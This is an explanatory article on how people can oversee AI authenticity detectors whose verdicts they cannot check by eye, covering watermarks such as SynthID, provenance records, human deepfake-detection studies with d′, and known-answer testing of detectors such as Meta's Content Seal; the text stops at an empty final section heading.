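# Overseeing AI authenticity verdicts that people cannot check by looking or listening

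## What the machine detects and people cannot

Authenticity detection is the task of deciding whether a photograph, video, sound recording or medical scan is what it appears to be, or whether someone fabricated or altered it. Software now does much of this work. A *detector* is any automated system that judges whether an item is authentic. A *verdict* is the detector's output on one item, such as "made with AI" or "no watermark found". The *reviewer* is the person who receives the verdict and may accept, question or override it. Many detectors use signals too faint for people to see or hear, so the reviewer often has to rely on a verdict they cannot confirm by looking or listening.

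A fact-checker clearing a photograph for publication might upload it to a checking site and be told that it carries an invisible watermark, a signal that an AI company's software hid in the image when generating it. Zooming in, raising the contrast or turning the colours to grey would reveal nothing, because the picture would look the same whether the verdict was right or wrong.

Schenk writes in *Warning*, an analysis for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, that fact-checkers and journalists now frequently check for SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, and that finding it is a very strong sign of AI involvement. Its absence is much weaker evidence that AI was not involved, because another company's tool may have made the picture. Schenk wrote the article after a fault, since repaired, made Google's Gemini chatbot contradict itself about the same video.

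An authenticity verdict can be based on four things: a watermark, the traces that a camera or image generator leaves by accident, a classifier trained on real and fake examples, or a signed record of the file's history.

### Watermarks

A toy example shows how a machine can be nearly certain of something that nobody can see. Someone cuts a square of 100 by 100 pixels, 10,000 in all, from a photograph of a plain grey wall. Brightness runs from 0 for black to 255 for white, and camera noise scatters the pixels around the wall's true grey with a standard deviation of 5 levels. The person then draws up a secret random list of 10,000 pluses and minuses, one for each pixel, and raises the pixel by 0.2 levels for a plus or lowers it by 0.2 for a minus. Files store whole levels, so in practice about one pixel in five moves by a single level. The average shift is less than a thousandth of the brightness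 range and a twenty-fifth of the noise.

The detector holds the same list. It takes each pixel's departure from the average grey, flips the sign wherever the list has a minus, and adds up the 10,000 results. In an unmarked square the noise has nothing to do with the list, so the terms mostly cancel: the total lands near zero, with a standard deviation of 5 × √10,000 = 500. In the marked square every pixel adds an extra 0.2 in the same direction, and the total centres on 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,000. The expected score is the ratio of the two:

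0.2 × √10,000 / 5 = 4 standard deviations

Chance alone produces a score that high about 3 times in 100,000. The signal grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number, so the detector can find a very faint mark if the picture is large enough. A person looking at the square has no list, so they cannot calculate the score.

The same arithmetic shows why cropping makes a watermark harder to detect. If only a quarter of the square remains, the expected score drops to 2, which chance exceeds about 2 times in 100. The detector also has to work out which part of the list belongs to the remaining pixels. Real watermarks vary widely in how well they survive cropping. The benchmark *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) includes a test that crops images to a quarter of their area and then tries to read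 the hidden bits. The readings were no better than chance for several watermarks, but 83% of the bits were correct for PixelSeal and 96% for WAM.

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial system that uses a pair of trained neural networks instead of a fixed list of pluses and minuses. The encoder makes small changes to a finished image, and the decoder gives a score for whether such changes are present. The networks are trained to tell marked images from unmarked ones even after compression, rotation, photo filters and other ordinary edits, while keeping the visible difference below a set limit. To check that limit, team members compared original and marked copies side by side, with zoom, and tried to pick out the marked one. The team usually aimed for a success rate within ten percentage points of chance, even though these testers had learned what earlier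 versions of the mark looked like.

The chance calculation in the toy example does not hold for a trained network. Earlier work often treated the decoder's output bits as fair coin flips and calculated the false-alarm rate by formula, but the bits usually do not behave that way. Gowal and colleagues instead run the decoder on a set of images they know to be unmarked. For a new image, they count how many of the unmarked images scored at least as high, add one, and divide by the size of the set plus one. If the set holds 99,999 images and none scored as high, the result is 1 in 100,000. A set of 999 images cannot give a figure below 1 in 1,000, however strong the signal. The method also allows the detector to abstain when a score fits both marked and unmarked images.

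The count applies to a new image only if that image resembles the ones in the set. Flat-colour logos, pixel art and sparse line drawings are common online but rare in standard image collections. Gowal and colleagues found that such content could be hard to mark invisibly, or that the mark could be fragile.

### Traces and classifiers

A camera's sensor leaves an unintended pattern in its photographs because no two pixels respond to light quite equally, and the differences stay much the same from one photograph to the next. An examiner who has the camera, or enough photographs from it, can isolate this pattern by averaging many images so that the scenes cancel out. The examiner then checks whether the disputed photograph matches the pattern, pixel by pixel, more closely than chance would explain. This is close to the test for the toy watermark, with the sensor's pattern in place of the secret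 list. A match ties the photograph to that camera. If the pattern is missing from a patch, somebody may have pasted something in, but heavy compression or an overexposed sky can also erase it.

Image generators leave another kind of trace. Many of them build a picture by enlarging a coarse grid in steps, which can leave faint, regular repetitions. These are hard to see in the picture but stand out when software breaks it down into frequencies, as mains hum does in a sound recording. EBU Spotlight (2026), a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, describes a detector from the chipmaker Nvidia that uses statistical and frequency traces in video. It gives a score for each frame and an overall probability that the video is synthetic. Because it needs no watermark, it should work on videos from many generators. EBU Spotlight had mixed results with the demonstration version. A worry about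 this approach in general is that the traces are unintentional, so future generators may not leave them.

Developers can also exploit such traces without knowing what they are. To build a classifier, they collect a set of genuine items and a set of fakes, adjust a network's weights until its scores separate the two, and then choose a cutoff score. This procedure does not require the network to use features that a forensic examiner would recognise as signs of forgery. If the genuine photographs came mostly from phones and the fakes mostly from one website, the network may separate phone files from website files, and it will do very well on any test drawn from the same two sets.

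Gowal and colleagues consider classifiers generally less reliable than watermarks, though that view deserves somewhat less weight because they built a watermark themselves. They are still right that a classifier may correctly flag an image as synthetic without establishing where it came from. But classifiers need no cooperation from whoever made the fake, so they can be used on pictures from tools that add no watermark, where a watermark reader is no use.

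### Provenance records

A provenance record is signed data, attached to a file, about where the file came from and how it was edited. It can support a verdict without anyone examining the picture. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and records that follow it are called Content Credentials. When a camera or editing program produces a file, it records what it did, computes a short digital fingerprint of the content, and signs both with a cryptographic signature that only the holder of a private key can produce. Checking software later recomputes the fingerprint and tests the signature against a list of trusted issuers. If someone has altered the picture since then, the fingerprints no longer match.

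So the signer vouches only for the history of the file, not for the scene it shows. A camera that signs its photographs would also sign a sharp photograph of a screen showing a fake, and the record would be valid. OpenAI similarly states on a help page that its own signals do not guarantee that content is accurate, unedited or in its proper context.

Records are also easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, file format changes, resizing and screenshots among the things that can strip or break them. OpenAI therefore now puts both a record and a SynthID watermark into its images. The record holds more detail, but the watermark is more likely to survive. If OpenAI's checking tool finds neither, it gives no definite answer about whether the image came from the company.

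### Names for the errors

To call a verdict wrong, someone has to know the *ground truth*, which is what the item really is, as established by some means other than the detector. A *false positive* is a genuine item that the detector labels fake, and a *false negative* is a fake that it misses. *Sensitivity* is the share of fakes that the detector catches, and *specificity* is the share of genuine items that it clears.

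Whoever sets the cutoff trades one rate against the other. In the toy example marked squares score 4 on average, but noise moves any single square up or down by about one standard deviation. If the marked squares are the fakes and the unmarked ones are genuine, the choice looks like this:

| Cutoff (standard deviations) | Sensitivity | False positives per 100,000 genuine squares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | about 2,300 |
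| 3 | 84% | about 135 |
| 4 | 50% | about 3 |

A sensitivity figure therefore means little without the matching specificity. OpenAI reports both for textGrain, its text watermark, which works rather like the toy example. A secret key tilts the model's choice of words, and a detector with the same key checks whether a passage follows the pattern more often than it would by chance. With the cutoff set for a false-positive rate of 1% (99% specificity), the detector caught 69.0% of the Spanish test passages and 42.2% of the Romanian ones, before any strengthening of the watermark in the weaker languages.

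Image watermarks do far better. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a version of SynthID that Google offers to partners caught 99.72% of marked images under the worst-case transformations tested, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That figure comes from Google's researchers, and Rijo found no accuracy rates in the documents behind the company's public checking site.

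Even if the 99.72% figure carries over to the public site, it is a share of *watermarked* images, and a newsroom wants to know whether a picture is fake, watermarked or not. Suppose half the fakes that reach the newsroom come from tools that add no SynthID mark. A flawless detector of the mark would then catch only half the fakes. For the rest, "no watermark found" would be correct about the watermark but a false negative for someone asking whether the picture is fake.

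A positive result is similarly limited. A photographer may use an AI tool to tidy up the sky in a genuine picture and get back a file with a watermark in it. OpenAI states that a signal alone does not show whether its tools generated the content or only edited it, or how much they changed. People have to decide whether a retouched photograph is a fake before they can count errors, and a detector cannot make that decision.

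### Who can run a check

Google limited its standalone SynthID site to selected journalists, researchers and other testers until autumn 2026. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced a public version in October. The site returns either "Watermark detected" or "Watermark not detected", and its front page carries the warning "This is not a general AI detector". According to the site's guidance, as reported by Rijo, the system in very rare cases detects a watermark in content that nobody watermarked, and users should collect more than one piece of evidence before making a decision. The terms ban bulk checking by software. The site detects watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, and Apple will join soon, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. People can also run SynthID checks in the Gemini app, Google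 Search and Chrome.

Several other companies opened detectors to the public in 2026. The table draws on EBU Spotlight's survey and the companies' own pages.

| Detector | What it reads | Media | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID site | SynthID watermarks from Google and partner companies | Images, video, audio | Anyone who signs in, within daily limits |
| OpenAI's verification page | SynthID watermarks and Content Credentials from OpenAI tools | Images, audio, PDFs | Anyone; text checks only for approved research and similar institutions |
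| Meta's detector (preview) | Content Seal, Meta's own watermark | Images, video, audio | Anyone |
| TikTok's detector (preview) | Watermarks and provenance records from tools made by its parent company, ByteDance | Images, video | Anyone |
| Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector | Traces left by video generators | Video | Broadcasters, news agencies and content moderators; public demonstration |

Each of these detectors except Nvidia's detects only the signals of its own company or a small group of partners. A fact-checker with a picture of unknown origin may have to try four sites, and even if all four find nothing, the picture could still have come from a generator that none of them covers. Edits can also make a detector miss its own company's pictures, as Reuters found when it tested Meta's tool on cropped images.

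Many people who never visit such a site will still face a verdict. On December 2, 2026, Meta announced that it would limit the reach of realistic AI content on Instagram and Facebook when it detects that the poster has not labelled it. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that posters can add the label or ask for a review if they think Meta made a mistake. Someone whose genuine video was wrongly flagged as AI would be contesting a signal that they have probably never heard of and that neither they nor a human reviewer at Meta could see.

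### When a reviewer can confirm a verdict

How much a reviewer can do about a doubtful verdict depends on what other evidence is available. In the easiest cases, the detector points to something a person can then see. For example, if the software flags two patches of a crowd photograph as copies of each other, the reviewer can compare the outlined patches on the screen and confirm that the same people appear in both.

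Knowing where to look for a watermark does not always let a reviewer see it. Google's 2025 announcement of the test version, *SynthID Detector*, describes a display that highlights the parts of an image most likely to carry the watermark. If the display highlights a patch of sky, that patch will look like the sky next to it.

People who cannot see the signal may still be able to find out the truth another way. The fact-checker with the watermarked photograph might trace the photographer and ask for the original file, talk to someone who was there, or find a second picture of the same moment from a different angle. A radiologist who doubts a scan may be able to repeat it. A second instrument can also help if it measures something different. Google's site and OpenAI's page both read SynthID marks in OpenAI's images, so if they agree about such an image, the fact-checker learns little more than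 from one alone. Testing the picture against the sensor pattern of the camera that supposedly took it would provide new evidence.

Sometimes the detector's verdict is the only evidence of whether a picture is authentic. An anonymous account posts the picture and disappears, no original turns up, and nobody can identify the street. Unless new evidence surfaces, neither the reviewer nor anyone else can tell whether the verdict is correct. If it is wrong, the detector's error count will not include the mistake, because counting it would require knowing whether the picture is authentic.

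Whether people can check a verdict can change with the available evidence and with who is looking, even if the detector stays the same. A verdict on a photograph that no one could check becomes checkable when a witness comes forward. An experienced examiner may also see a seam that a newcomer misses even with an arrow pointing to it.

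## Finding out what reviewers can perceive

Reviewers who can tell fake videos from real ones by watching them can catch some of a detector's mistakes, but those who can't will need other evidence. A newsroom or hospital that relies on reviewers should therefore test whether they can tell the difference before deciding what to ask of them.

### How to run the test

A *known-answer test* uses items that the tester knows for certain are real or fake, such as photographs straight from a colleague's camera and fakes that the tester generated. The reviewer sees the items in random order, without knowing how many are fake, and judges each one. The tester then calculates the *hit rate* (or sensitivity), which is the share of fake items that the reviewer calls fake, and the *false-alarm rate*, which is the share of genuine items that the reviewer calls fake.

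Apart from their authenticity, the genuine and fake items should be as alike as possible. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, had an AI model describe genuine clips of people speaking in public, then gave the descriptions to seven video generators. They also cut every clip to five seconds and removed the sound. Otherwise, participants might have picked out the fakes by their subject or length.

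A long session can distort the result too. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a study of AI-written news, participants became more accurate over the first 15 to 20 items. After about 30 items, their accuracy fell, and they increasingly answered "fake" by default.

A high hit rate may only mean that someone says "fake" a lot. Suppose Ana and Ben each judge 50 fakes and 50 genuine photographs. Ana flags 40 of the fakes and 20 of the genuine ones. Ben flags 27 and 8. Ana catches more fakes, but she also raises more false alarms, and it is hard to say by eye which of them sees more. The usual measure is *d′* ("dee-prime"):

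d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Any spreadsheet program has a function for this.

Ana: z(80%) − z(40%) = 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09

Ben: z(54%) − z(16%) = 0.10 + 0.99 = 1.09

So they discriminate equally well, but Ana is more willing to say "fake". Someone who called 90% of both the real and the fake items fake would catch 45 of the 50 fakes and have a d′ of zero.

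The toy watermark in the previous section had a d′ of 4 at every cutoff. A person who judges equal numbers of real and fake items, with no bias toward either answer, gets about 69% right at a d′ of 1, 84% at 2 and 93% at 3. The formula assumes that people's impressions of real and fake items follow bell curves of equal width, which is only roughly true.

A test of a hundred items gives only a rough estimate. Ana's true d′ could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.6 and 1.6, so the test can distinguish an expert from someone who is guessing, but it cannot rank two colleagues of similar ability.

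### Faces, voices and videos

Most people do badly on average. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, pooled results on *deepfakes*, meaning AI-generated content that passes for real:

| Medium | Average accuracy | Interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62% | 38–83% | 8 |
| Video | 57% | 48–67% | 26 |
| Images | 53% | 42–65% | 18 |
| Text | 52% | 37–66% | 15 |
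| All | 56% | 49–62% | 67 |

Every interval includes 50%, the score for guessing, but the intervals are too wide to show much about any particular group of reviewers. The audio interval, for instance, is compatible with people doing worse than chance or quite well. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), a later meta-analysis of still faces alone, covered 36 studies and found 56.1% accuracy, slightly above chance.

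Training seems to help somewhat. In *As good as chance*, accuracy averaged 65% (interval 55–74%) in experiments that tried to improve it. Those experiments included AI help and exaggerated fakes as well as feedback training, so the gain from training alone is unclear. Stockner and colleagues found 62.2% accuracy in similar experiments on faces. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025) reviewed 40 studies in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* and reported that efforts to improve accuracy had mixed results.

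Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, tested people and algorithms on the same material at the University of Florida. 2,203 students each rated 200 faces, half of them photographs and half made by StyleGAN2, an older face generator. The students recognised 67% of the real faces but only 31% of the fakes. They called about a third of the faces fake whether or not they were, so d′ was about zero. One neural network got 97% of both kinds right, and a second algorithm got 79% right overall.

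For video the result was reversed, and people did better than the algorithms. Another 1,901 students watched 70 ten-second clips, half of them with manipulated faces. They recognised 75% of the real clips and 50% of the fakes, for a d′ of about 0.7. The better of two algorithms caught 83% of the fakes but also flagged 86% of the real videos, so its verdicts were no help in telling them apart. Neither algorithm had trained on this collection of videos, and Pehlivanoglu and colleagues had deliberately left out detectors that had, so a different detector might have done better than the students.

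The fakes in that study are also old. Shykula and colleagues showed volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, clips from two earlier collections mixed with clips from 2025 and 2026 generators. The volunteers caught 75% and 70% of the fakes in the two earlier collections but only 53% of the newer ones. They wrongly flagged about a quarter of the genuine clips in each collection. Their sensitivity (d′) was therefore 1.3 and 1.1 on the older collections and 0.8 on the new one.

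Results differ widely between generators, which the single figure of 0.8 does not show. The table compares the volunteers' answers with the results of DFD-HR, one of nine detectors that Shykula and colleagues tested. *AUC* is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen genuine item. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

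| Source of the clip | Called fake by people | People's d′ | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 77% | 1.4 | 0.44 |
| Wan 2.6 | 75% | 1.4 | 0.64 |
| Kling 3.0 | 58% | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Veo 3.1 | 47% | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Wan 2.2, animating a real frame | 34% | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| LTX 2.3, animating a real frame | 25% | 0.0 | 0.84 |
| Genuine clips | 24% | | |

The volunteers flagged the LTX clips no more often than genuine footage. The detector did better on those clips than on any others in the table, so it must have used traces that people did not see. The volunteers flagged Grok's clips more often than genuine footage, but the detector did worse on them than on the LTX clips. Each generator's figure is based on only 107 to 132 answers, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is far too large to be due to chance.

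Reviewers' accuracy can also depend on what a clip shows. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) asked 87 untrained viewers about 36 silent clips. The viewers wrongly called 36% of the real clips AI-generated, and about half of the real nature footage. Half of all the clips were AI-generated and viewers answered "AI" to about 47%, so the averages do not really support the paper's claim of a general bias towards assuming that clips are synthetic. Nature footage does look like a specific weakness, so a picture desk that mostly handles storms and wildfires should test its reviewers on those.

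### X-rays, with and without a warning

*Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a test of 17 radiologists from six countries on 264 X-rays, half of them genuine. ChatGPT made 77 of the fakes, which showed several parts of the body. RoentGen, a Stanford model, made the rest, all chest X-rays.

In the first round, the radiologists did not know what the study was about. They rated the quality of 154 images, including the 77 from ChatGPT, and gave diagnoses. Blum (2026), in *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists*, reports that 41% of the radiologists, about seven of the 17, said they had noticed AI-generated images when the researchers then asked whether anything had seemed unusual. The other ten did not report noticing any of the 77 fakes. A single fabricated scan in an ordinary working day would presumably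 be even easier to miss. Blum also reports that 76% of the radiologists had not known that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays.

Once warned that some images were fake, the radiologists averaged 75% accuracy. If their errors were evenly split between real and fake images, that is a d′ of about 1.3. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92% on ChatGPT's images and from 62% to 78% on RoentGen's. Years of experience made no difference, although specialists in bones and joints did better than others. The fakes tended to look too perfect, with overly smooth bones, very straight spines and unusually symmetrical lungs.

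So at least some of these fakes had flaws that a radiologist could see, but many of the radiologists did not look for them until told to. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a review of 30 recent studies, describes a small experiment with a similar result. People who knew that their chat partner might be an AI identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know. A reviewer's score in an announced test therefore probably overstates their accuracy in routine work. Slipping a few known fakes into the ordinary queue would give a better estimate.

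### Readers who can spot AI-written text

Practice can make people much better at recognizing AI-generated text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine people to read articles, half written by humans and half by AI. In the first batch, the four who seldom or never used AI for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-generated, for a d′ of roughly 0.1. The five who used it often flagged 93% and 4%, for a d′ of about 3.2, with no training or feedback. The majority vote of those five was wrong on one of 300 articles.

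The nine were not a random sample. One frequent user did almost perfectly in a first trial, and Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. This shows that such readers exist, but not how common they are. Ramos found that 17 of the 30 studies reported no reliable ability to beat chance. Among the exceptions, two people who rate applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) reports that one well-informed reader judged 108 of 120 research introductions correctly, with Claude as the only AI writer.

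Experts can also lose their ability to spot AI text when a new model appears. One of Russell's five experts caught between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in the first three batches, but only 17% of those from OpenAI's newer o1-pro model, and none when that model was also instructed to sound human. Testing this reader only on the earlier models would not have revealed the problem. All the models in that study are now old, so even the four experts who kept up would need testing again.

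People can learn this skill partly because the evidence is on the page. The expert readers pointed to words that AI often uses, such as "crucial" and "testament", formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings, all of which a colleague can check. Current AI models can also quote the passages behind their verdicts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text* that the best of these models match specialised text detectors.

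Testing reviewers is more reliable than asking them how good they are. The four inexperienced readers rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, not far below the experts' 4.4. Feedback may help reviewers judge their own ability. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers read pairs of texts and tried to pick the AI-written one in each. Those who were told the right answer after every pair became more accurate, and their confidence came to match their performance better.

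### A signal that radiologists could not find

For some signals, every attempt to show people where they are has failed so far. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. The task is a good test of what machines can detect and people cannot, although it doesn't involve fakes, because radiologists widely believe it to be almost impossible and the researchers could score the networks against what patients had reported.

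Three collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and one from Emory University, supplied about 680,000 images from 209,000 patients. Smaller collections covered chest CT scans, mammograms, hands and necks. The networks identified Black patients from chest X-rays with AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99. They still reached 0.96 to 0.98 when the researchers trained them on one collection and tested them on another, so they had not merely learned features specific to one hospital's images. For chest CT, the AUC was 0.96, falling to 0.87 and 0.90 on scans from other collections. For mammograms, it was 0.81.

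The researchers then looked for an ordinary explanation. If the networks were detecting body build, for example, body-mass index alone should predict race well, and the networks should fail among patients of similar build.

| Possible explanation | AUC using only this information | AUC from scans with this removed or held steady |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 | |
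| Diagnosed disease | 0.57–0.61 | 0.94 |
| Bone density | | 0.94–0.96 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | 0.64–0.65 | |

None of these accounts for the result. The 0.94 for disease comes from X-rays on which doctors had found nothing wrong. But when Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on data with disease spread equally across racial groups, its AUC was only 0.75. Disease may therefore contribute something, though 0.75 is still well above the AUC from the diagnoses alone.

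Damaging the images reduced the networks' performance surprisingly little. When one filter removed fine detail but kept the broad shapes, performance held up until the images were badly degraded. Another filter kept fine texture but removed the broad shapes, and the networks still performed well on images that the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise as X-rays. AUC was 0.74 to 0.80 with added noise and 0.64 to 0.72 with blurring. It stayed above 0.95 at a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels and was better than chance at 4 by 4.

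The signal was also spread across the image. Networks usually did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. When the researchers used heat maps to find the areas that seemed to influence a network's output most and covered those areas up, AUC was still at least 0.67. A heat map would therefore have given a radiologist little to check.

There are two reasons for caution. First, Gichoya and colleagues mention an earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues that reached an AUC of only 0.66 on 1,296 chest X-rays, and they suggest that its training method may explain the difference. Second, their list of experiments includes no test of radiologists. The profession firmly believes that people cannot do the task, which is very plausible, but the study did not measure a human d′ for it.

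A radiologist who oversees a diagnostic system cannot tell from the scans whether it is using race. Gichoya and colleagues recommend comparing the system's performance across racial groups, which people can do without seeing what the system detects in the scans. The comparison requires hospitals to record race alongside the images.

### Items that look alike to a checker

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a simple mathematical account of such limits. Any checker, human or machine, divides all possible items into groups whose members it cannot tell apart. If P(s) is what the checker perceives of item s, and g is the rule that turns this into an answer, then P(s) = P(s′) implies g(P(s)) = g(P(s′)). The checker must therefore give the same answer for any two items in the same group.

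If one item is genuine and the other is fake, the reviewer will get at least one of them wrong. Telling the reviewer to be stricter changes g, which can only change which item they get wrong. Avoiding the error requires changing P, for instance with a magnifier or a detector.

A reviewer has to be able to tell items apart and also know what the difference means, so a low test score can come from a problem with either. The radiologists who overlooked unnaturally smooth bones may have been able to see the smoothness without knowing it was a warning sign. Feedback is an easy way to find out. If a reviewer's d′ rises once they learn the right answers, they were able to perceive the difference. If it stays at zero after plenty of practice, more training of the same kind is unlikely to help.

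Mahran's second result is that adding a checker helps only if it separates at least two items that all the existing checkers confuse. For example, a reviewer might see four pictures: A is a genuine photograph with a signed camera record, B is a flawless fake with a watermark, C is a fake with a mangled hand, and D is a flawless fake with no watermark. The reviewer notices only the hand, so can tell C from the rest. A second reviewer who also notices only the hand adds nothing. A watermark detector separates B but not A from D, and checking for a signed record separates those two. In the video results above, people and DFD-HR each caught fakes that the other tended to miss, so either could add something to the other, although combining their answers well is a separate problem.

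The idealised model assumes that a checker always responds to the same item in the same way, remembers nothing from one item to the next, and either can or cannot tell two items apart. Real reviewers learn, get tired and change their minds, and a d′ of 0.3 means that they can sometimes tell two items apart but usually cannot. In the theory, two pictures shown side by side count as a new item, so a reviewer who confuses them when they appear separately may still tell them apart when they appear together.

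A second reviewer with the same perceptual abilities can be more useful in practice than in theory, because people are inconsistent. Russell's five experts individually missed between 3% and 41% of the AI-written articles, while their majority vote missed fewer than 1%. Voting corrected many individual lapses, but it would not help with a fake that looks genuine to all five.

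## Testing the detector on cases with known answers

Reviewers can find out how often a detector is wrong by giving it items they already know to be real or fake and counting its mistakes, as in the known-answer tests for people. Nobody involved has to be able to spot a fake or understand how the detector works.

### Collecting the items

The tester needs to be sure of each answer without relying on another detector's verdict. Photographs and fakes that the tester made are safe choices, as in a test of reviewers, but they aren't much like a stranger's forgery that has been circulating online for a week.

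*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated online, many as evidence for claims about public events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The researchers included an AI image only if they had evidence about that particular image, such as its maker's admission, the photograph it was edited from, or a fact-checker's published findings. A false caption was not enough, because people also put false captions on genuine photographs. This requirement keeps the labels reliable but leaves out forgeries that nobody has exposed, which may well be harder to detect.

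Sometimes the labels themselves depend partly on detectors. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected suspected deepfakes that circulated in 2024. A skilled impersonator can sound just like a cloned voice, so when no source settled the matter, the labellers called a recording fake only if they heard something implausible in it and at least two commercial detectors also flagged it. A clone that fooled the detectors could not be labelled fake under this rule. The best commercial audio detector scored 89%, higher than the best commercial image and video detectors, and Chandra and colleagues think the labelling probably explains much of that.

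The test items should also match what the detector will face in use. Bellingcat's *Testing AI or Not* (2023) first tried an image detector on 100 AI images in their original files, of one to two megabytes each, but investigators often have only a much smaller, compressed copy. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025), written for the human rights organisation WITNESS, sets out criteria for judging detectors under six headings: performance on real-world material, clear explanations, accessibility, fairness, durability as generators change, and fit with other ways of verifying content. The questions under the first heading are a good guide to choosing test items. They cover whether the detector can cope with low-resolution and compressed files, with music or overlapping voices, and with kinds of fake that its developers have not seen.

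These questions come from cases that WITNESS handled. One video supposedly showed the president of the Philippines taking cocaine, but its picture quality was too poor for detectors to be useful. Loud music made it harder to analyse a recording attributed to the president of Georgia. Chandra and colleagues measured such effects on audio detectors they trained on part of their own collection. Accuracy was about 18% lower on clips with background music, mostly because the detectors missed more fakes, and 7% lower on speech in languages other than English. A radio station in Tbilisi should therefore test a detector on Georgian speech, including some with background music.

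If the developer has trained the detector on the test items, it may score well only because it has memorized them. In *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics*, Roca, Postiglione and colleagues (2025) released only 250 images or 10 videos from each generator, partly so that the set would be too small to train on. They admit that they cannot stop detector makers from using it, and they advise buyers not to judge commercial detectors by it. Buyers are better off testing with a private set of colleagues' recent photographs and output from the latest generators.

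Test results need separate figures for false positives and false negatives. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a detector called AIDE that called nearly everything real. It classified 99.3% of real images correctly but caught only 0.1% of fakes. Its accuracy was 49.7% on their collection, which was half fake, but would be 94% on a collection with only 5% fakes.

### The Reuters test of Meta's detector

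In July 2026 Meta released a preview of its Content Seal detector together with a new image generator, Muse Image. Meta said on its website that the detector could identify the generator's images even after cropping. Reuters journalists made 40 images with Muse Image and ran them through the detector, then cropped each to between a third and a half of its original size and ran them again. Vyas and Davis (2026) report in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images* that the detector verified all 40 originals but failed on 22 of the cropped versions (55%). Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal.

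A detector can get a perfect score on 40 originals and still miss some in later use. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of 40 successes in a row is (1 − p)⁴⁰. At a miss rate of 7%, or one original in 14, that chance is 0.93⁴⁰, or about 5.5%, so the detector would still get a perfect score about once in 18 such tests. Statisticians usually treat the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5% as the highest plausible rate after a perfect score. That rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of items.

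| Items tested without an error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to anyone who tests with ten videos from each generator, as in the MNW set. A detector could judge all ten videos from one generator correctly and still miss a quarter of that generator's output.

The detector found 18 of the 40 cropped images, or 45%, with a 95% interval of roughly 31% to 60%. Its true detection rate for such crops could therefore be a third or more than half. Even 60% is far below the 93% or more that the results on the originals support, so cropping did hurt detection. Both tests used the same 40 pictures, so a difference in subject matter cannot explain the drop.

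Such a crop would make the toy watermark from the first section much harder to detect. With a third of the pixels left, its expected score falls from 4 to 4 × √(1/3) = 2.3, and sensitivity at a cutoff of 3 drops from 84% to about 25%. With half left, the expected score is 2.8 and sensitivity is about 43%. Content Seal works differently, so these figures don't predict how Meta's detector would perform.

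Vyas and Davis report no test on genuine photographs, so their results give no false-positive rate. A detector that answered "made with Meta AI" every time would also have scored 40 out of 40 on the originals. Showing that the false-positive rate is below 1% takes about 300 genuine photographs of different scenes, all classified correctly. Twenty frames from one football match are so alike that they add little more than one would. The 638 photographs that Yu and colleagues used come from only 89 web pages, so their false-positive figures are probably less precise than they would be with 638 unrelated photographs.

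### How detectors do on material from the wild

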